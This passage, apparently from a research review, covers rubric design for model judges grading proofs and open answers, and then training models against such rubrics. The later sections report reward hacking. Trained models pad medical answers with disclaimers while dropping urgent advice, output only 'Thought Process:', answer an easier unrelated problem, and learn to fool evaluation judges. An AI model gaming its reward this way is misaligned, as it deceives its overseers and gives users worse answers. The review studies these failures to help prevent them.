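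The method also depends on many correct solutions. Famous olympiad problems have them, but a new question may have only its author's solution. The first prompt keeps forum posts even if they may be wrong, and a later prompt presents the chosen post as correct, so someone has to screen the collected solutions for errors beforehand.

### Rubrics built on milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result that earns marks no matter how the response reaches it. For the olympiad problem about polynomials, a step-based checkpoint requires the response to use the pigeonhole principle, whereas a milestone would require a proof that two neighbouring coefficients of some product of the factors are both zero. The judge still has to check that proof.

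Mahdavi and colleagues compared milestones with three other ways of writing the rubric in step 4. In the "approachability" version, ideas that are harder to think of earn more points. The table gives the MAE and the quadratic weighted kappa, for which higher is better.

| Rubric | MathArena: MAE | MathArena: kappa | Shortlist: MAE | Shortlist: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
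| Approachability | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Approachability and milestones | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The milestones' lower errors may not come from their tolerance of other routes, since the approachability rubric did about as well with points tied to the steps of one solution. Both may have had lower errors because they divided the marks more as the human graders did. On MathArena, milestones gave a slightly lower rank correlation than plain steps, 0.71 against 0.75.

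Combining the two approaches removed the gain. Mahdavi and colleagues think they conflict because the difficulty of an idea depends on the particular solution, while a milestone can be independent of any solution. On the shortlist problems, averaging the marks from separate graders worked better. The average mark across the three successful rubrics and a version without a rubric had an error of 1.11, lower than any single version. This may have helped because a response that doesn't fit one rubric might fit another, which would partly protect against a narrow key, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

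Milestones don't help a judge grade a response that never reaches the listed results, such as the one from the pupil who added up the mechanics' hours first. A proof by induction might also avoid the two zero coefficients. Such a proof deserves full marks if it is complete, but the judge can't use the milestones to measure the progress of an incomplete one.

### Separate scored paths

If an author knows several good methods, the scheme can give each one its own list of marks. The prompt that Ma and colleagues used to generate schemes allows this. The judge has to score each method separately and keep the highest subtotal. Steps that several methods share count only once.

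A geometry marking scheme from Qu and colleagues shows why the judge must not add together marks from different paths. The task is to prove that four points lie on one circle, in a figure with a point *O* inside a triangle and another point *P* constructed from it. The expected path earns 4 marks for showing that *O* and *P* are isogonal conjugates, meaning that at each corner of the triangle the lines to *O* and *P* are mirror images in the line that bisects the angle. Applying a theorem about such points earns the other 3. The second path earns 4 marks for finding the angles that determine *P*, and 3 for proving the result directly from them.

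The first 4 marks on the two paths reward essentially the same progress. A response that gets this far and stops would earn 4 + 4 = 8 if the judge added the marks from both paths, more than the maximum of 7. Counting only the higher-scoring path gives it 4.

With a list for each path, a weak judge can still award most marks by comparison. But the author has to anticipate the paths, and the ProofBench prompt doesn't encourage this. It mentions that other approaches are possible, but instructs the author model to treat the official solution as authoritative and not to "introduce, 'fix,' or critique" it. The experts who reviewed the schemes suggested adding an instruction to include marks for weaker results.

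Some human-written schemes don't need to list every path. Ma and colleagues gave the author model one such scheme as an example in some of their tests. It awards 7 points to any completely correct solution and uses its list of smaller achievements only for solutions that fall short, so a complete proof loses nothing for being unexpected. The judge has to recognise a complete proof without help from the list, but this may be the judgment it makes best. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this quite well in the *RefGrader* tests, even without a reference solution.

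### Criteria that leave the conclusion open

Paths and milestones depend on every correct response reaching the same result. When a grader has to accept any defensible conclusion, as in German law exams, the criteria must base credit on the argument. For the bicycle order, the criterion "concludes that there was a contract" could become "decides whether the e-mail accepted the order and gives a reason based on its wording".

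A weak judge can check whether the response takes a position and refers to the e-mail, but not whether the reason is good. The author can partly make up for this by listing arguments for each side. One list would include the argument that a customer could understand "we are processing your order" as agreement, and the other would include the argument that an automatic message only acknowledges the order. The judge would use the list for the side that the response takes. Giving both lists the same total marks would also prevent either conclusion from earning more just because the author thought of more arguments for it.

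This amounts to a separate path for each conclusion, and it has the same limit. A third defensible position would match neither list, so only a judge who knows the law could credit it. Nobody has yet shown that lists for both sides stop model judges from favouring the conclusion in the reference solution. An instruction to credit defensible alternatives didn't remove the disagreements in *BenGER*.

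### Referring unexpected responses

The remaining option is for the weak judge to apply the key and send responses that the key doesn't cover to a stronger judge or a person. The weak judge then only has to recognize that an argument is unexpected, not decide whether it is valid.

This is harder than it sounds, because wrong responses don't match the key either. In the previous section's example of 100 correct and 100 wrong responses, the weak judge with a key rejected 20 correct and 90 wrong ones. If it refers all of these to the second judge instead, that judge has to grade 110 of the 200 responses.

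Suppose instead that the weak judge can often tell a new method from a failed attempt at the expected one. It refers to the stronger judge 12 of the 16 correct responses with unexpected methods that it would have rejected, and 30 of the 90 wrong ones. As before, the stronger judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 15% of wrong ones.

| Procedure | Responses referred | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | Right verdicts |
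|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key only | 0 | 20 | 10 | 85% |
| Refer everything the key rejects | 110 | 2 | 23.5 | 87% |
| Refer only apparent new routes | 42 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 88% |

Selective referral halves the false rejections with 42 extra gradings. Referring everything nearly eliminates them, but it gives the stronger judge many more wrong responses that it could accept by mistake. The choice depends on whether false rejections or false acceptances matter more. The referred responses would probably be harder to grade than average, so the stronger judge might do worse than assumed here.

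Mahdavi and colleagues mention a physics grader that uses repeated answers from GPT-4o and passes some cases to people, though not because an answer departs from a key. Disagreement among judges could also trigger a referral, but the judges won't disagree if they all follow a narrow key and reject the same valid method.

Ma and colleagues tested a related division of labour. In one procedure, a model first judged whether the proof was correct and listed its main errors, and then the same model or another used this assessment to assign the mark. The error was 1.245 when o4-mini did both steps, 1.065 when o3 did both, and 1.126 when each did one. A stronger model can thus improve the result without doing all the grading. But every proof went through both steps, so the test doesn't show whether a weak judge can pick out the right proofs to refer to a stronger one.

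A stronger model can also miss errors. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that the weaker GPT-OSS had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments solved the problem, so the second judge for proofs like these may have to be a person.

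Referral can't correct the weak judge's false acceptances, because a wrong response that looks like the key never reaches the second judge. A developer would also have to send a random sample of accepted responses for checking to estimate how many are wrong.

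## Training a model against each kind of criterion

A judge used only for grading doesn't affect the responses it receives, but a judge used in training does, because the model becomes more likely to write whatever scored highly, including kinds of response that the rubric's author never considered.

### From a score to a reward

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a question, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one. A formula then compares each score with the rest of the group:

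advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four responses deserve 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the judge adds 0.05 to every score, the advantages stay the same. But if confident wording leads it to give the worst response 0.8, that response's advantage rises to +0.3, and the two that deserve 0.7 fall to −0.9 each. Training then favours confident wording, and after many rounds a style that was rare at first may appear in nearly every response.

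A model also learns from false rejections. If an answer key leaves out a valid method, responses that use that method score too low, so the model will tend to stop using it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, mentions a model that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If errors are random, the average reward for a correct response exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. In the earlier invented example with 20 unexpected responses, this difference is 0.70 for the answer key and 0.45 for the weak judge's judgment criterion. Both are positive, so either would train the model in the right direction. But if an error depends on something the model can write, the model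 can learn to trigger it. In one experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an error-free checker.

### Rubrics as Rewards and the claim about smaller judges

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the HealthBench questions they had not set aside for testing. In every condition in the table, the judge gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10, so the conditions differ only in what else the judge could read.

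| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Training with the best model-written rubrics therefore worked about as well as training with the physicians' rubrics. In a separate comparison, a fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) worked less well than question-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues think the general criteria missed what each question required.

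GPT-4o-mini, the usual training judge, also graded the trained models in the main comparison. A model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could therefore have received an inflated final score.

Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics help smaller judges most. When Qwen-7B was the judge, rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With Qwen-14B, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%. Across four judges, rubrics narrowed the gap between the best and worst results from 3.4 percentage points to 2.9. This is weak evidence that a rubric makes the choice of judge unimportant. Liu and colleagues later found that the choice still mattered when five judges used the same rubrics.

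In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller judges on the science rubrics from the same project. They compared each judge's verdicts with GPT-4o's using macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 or less for random guessing. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.443 when it generated its verdicts as text, and one with 8 billion scored 0.609. But a simple classifier applied to the smaller model's internal activations scored 0.835.

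The classifier also gave a better reward. Training with it raised the model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, while training with the 8-billion-parameter judge's written verdicts raised it to 0.594. The written verdicts also took more than ten times as long to produce. A small model can thus contain information about whether a response meets a criterion even when its written verdicts are unreliable. But the classifier had to learn from GPT-4o's verdicts, so this method still needs a strong judge at the start.

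### When the judge makes the mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from its judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected.

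| | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
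| Best HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the HealthBench score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have known when to stop training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit on the medical questions.

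The growth of the gap during training is better evidence of exploitation than its size. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its scores by a constant, while a widening gap means the model is adapting to the judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues had models sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response left unstated or unsupported. In 29.4%, it accepted a related concept or general relevance in place of the exact claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Many of these mistakes are errors in comparing a response with a stated requirement, so writing an answer key doesn't prevent them. Splitting criteria with several requirements might prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

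### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge would reward bad responses if the rubric omitted something important. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions by what the judge has to check. They then compared how often responses met each type of criterion before and after training with the stronger judge.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
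|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All criteria about content being present** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No other unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
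| **All criteria about content being absent** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. Some presence criteria, such as "uses clear language", call for judgment rather than an answer key, but about half the weight is for specific statements that a judge can look for. The absence criterion "Contains no medically incorrect statements" requires the judge to know medicine.

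The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. Responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose too.

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the ratings given without rubrics rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness. The training judge's errors can't explain most of this reversal, because that judge was the stronger one and the panel applied the rubrics itself.

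The rubric-free judges still had general criteria in their prompt, which listed five qualities and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The test therefore compares rubrics made up mostly of required content with judgment criteria applied by strong models. The prompt may also explain part of the preference for shorter answers.

Judge errors and rubric omissions can occur together. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a better model, as the judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Preventing the remaining decline requires a different reward.

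There is little evidence that adding penalties solves the problem. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models struggle to predict which mistakes matter. In *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026), about 26% of the criteria in the training data are penalties. Training on this data gave a HealthBench score of 41.5%, compared with 36.1% for training on other data with right-or-wrong rewards. But HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward content, so the higher score doesn't show that the penalties solved the problem.

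### When easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to how the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual weighted sum of verdicts as the reward. They measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question) and appropriateness (the score on separate physician-written criteria that the model never trained on). One of the appropriateness criteria requires an emergency referral that the response doesn't bury in a long text.

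Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop that advice, name one more item and still raise its reward substantially.

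Their alternative, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if the response makes a particular mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

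Suppose a group has two equally weighted criteria, an urgent referral and a list of warning signs, and the model includes the referral 10% of the time. If the model goes from including the list half the time to including it every time, its average score under a weighted sum rises by 25% of the group's points. With grouping, the score rises by only 5% of those points if the two criteria are independent, because the list earns points only when the referral is also there.

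Protocol-level rubrics also change what the judge reads. A model rewrites each group as a paragraph about what a good answer to that question achieves, with instructions not to list terms to check off. The result combines the two forms of criterion, because it can state the correct medical position but the judge has to read the whole answer to decide whether it meets the criterion.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers also trained models with the original criteria, word for word, but combined them differently.

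| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Original criteria, weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the maximum response length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubrics without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

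Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. One overall rating worked as well as the protocol-level rubrics, even though it leaves the weighing of the criteria to the judge. A judge that sees the whole list can mark down a response that misses the main decision, whatever else it includes. But different judges may weigh the same fault very differently, as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in the bone marrow example.

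These results qualify Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation but don't refute it. The criteria stayed the same, so the change in how points were summed must account for the improvement. But every trained model in the table remained at least 17 points below the untrained one, and the groups' points are still added together, so extra material still raised the score.

The appropriateness scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. The effect also varies by subject. In smaller samples, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't yet explain the increase in writing.

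### General criteria for proof quality

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a general rubric. A solution earns 1 if it is completely correct and clearly demonstrated, 0.5 if it is generally correct with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal errors or doesn't address the problem. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also had a reference solution.

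When this score was the only reward, accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Then the responses grew much longer and accuracy declined. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum of 1.0.

Late in the model's training, the researchers gave it a number theory problem three times. Each time it started on the problem, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and confidently answered that. The model had probably learned that a tidy solution to an easy problem earned a high score, even though the rubric gives 0 to a response that doesn't address the question.

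Before training, the judge had seemed reliable. It gave the same score as the majority of three people on 91.2% of 500 ordinary responses. But it had not been tested on the kinds of responses that the model only learned to write during training.

PAPO keeps the general rubric but lets it affect only responses with the right final answer, which a program checks, so that better reasoning is rewarded but wrong answers that look good are not. It calculates one advantage for correctness across the whole group and another for quality among the correct responses, then adds the two. If two of four responses are correct and have quality scores of 1 and 0.5, their totals are +2 and 0, and each wrong response gets −1.

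With this method, accuracy reached 51.3%, compared with 46.3% when only the final answer counted. A model trained with random scores in place of the quality scores did worse than one trained on the final answer alone, so the judge's scores contained useful information.

A larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised accuracy further, to 54.7%. But Tan and colleagues gave it a more detailed rubric with five levels instead of three, so the gain could come from either change. They tested it only within PAPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger judge would prevent the collapse when the quality score is the whole reward.

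### What a model can exploit when the judge has to decide

A model trained against a judgment criterion can exploit whatever the judge takes as a sign of quality, such as confident wording, extra material that hides an omission, or clear steps that prove something other than what was asked.

Some of these signs are unrelated to the subject. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept responses with a typical opening for a chain of reasoning. After training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". The judge had reference answers, so a key doesn't help if the judge doesn't compare the response with it.

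A model must encounter a weakness before training can reinforce it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this by building known biases into a rubric judge. Gupta and Joshi report experiments of this kind in which models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of eight biases and never exploited the other two. They also cite a study in which models trained by judges that reason before answering learned to fool the stronger judge used for evaluation, so a more capable judge may only change which tricks work.

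A model trained against an answer key can instead learn to include the listed content and neglect the rest, as the medical models did with disclaimers and named items.

### Which form fails sooner

When a question has one decisive answer that a program can check, training against criteria about quality fails sooner than training against the answer. Tan and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with each reward. When only the final answer counted, accuracy peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. With the general rubric alone, accuracy had already collapsed by then. The checkers also differed, since a program compared the final answers and a language model assessed the quality. A weak model that had to match answers with a key might be easier to exploit than the program was.

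For open questions, training against a long list of required content can make a model's answers worse very early. In a repeat of the medical experiment, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. With protocol-level rubrics, appropriateness was still 50.3 after 50 steps, but later fell to 35.3. These step counts can't be compared with those for mathematics, because the models, tasks and measures of failure differ.

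*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares timing, though outside text. It trained a model to show how clothes would look on a person. The reward from an itemised rubric peaked near step 40 and then fell well below its starting level, while the reward from a judge's overall rating peaked early and then fell slightly below its starting level. Exploiting a criterion means getting a high reward for bad work, and these rewards fell, so the result doesn't show which form is easier to exploit.

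For text, no study has yet trained the same model with the same judge on both answer-key and judgment versions of a rubric and tracked the results against independent criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of general and question-specific rubrics comes close, but it reports only final scores. QED-Nano trained a proof-writing model on question-specific marking schemes, but its model and judge differ from PAPO's. A study that filled this gap would have to use the same number of criteria, weights and method of combining them in both versions, because a weighted sum can cause damage even when the criteria's wording doesn't change.
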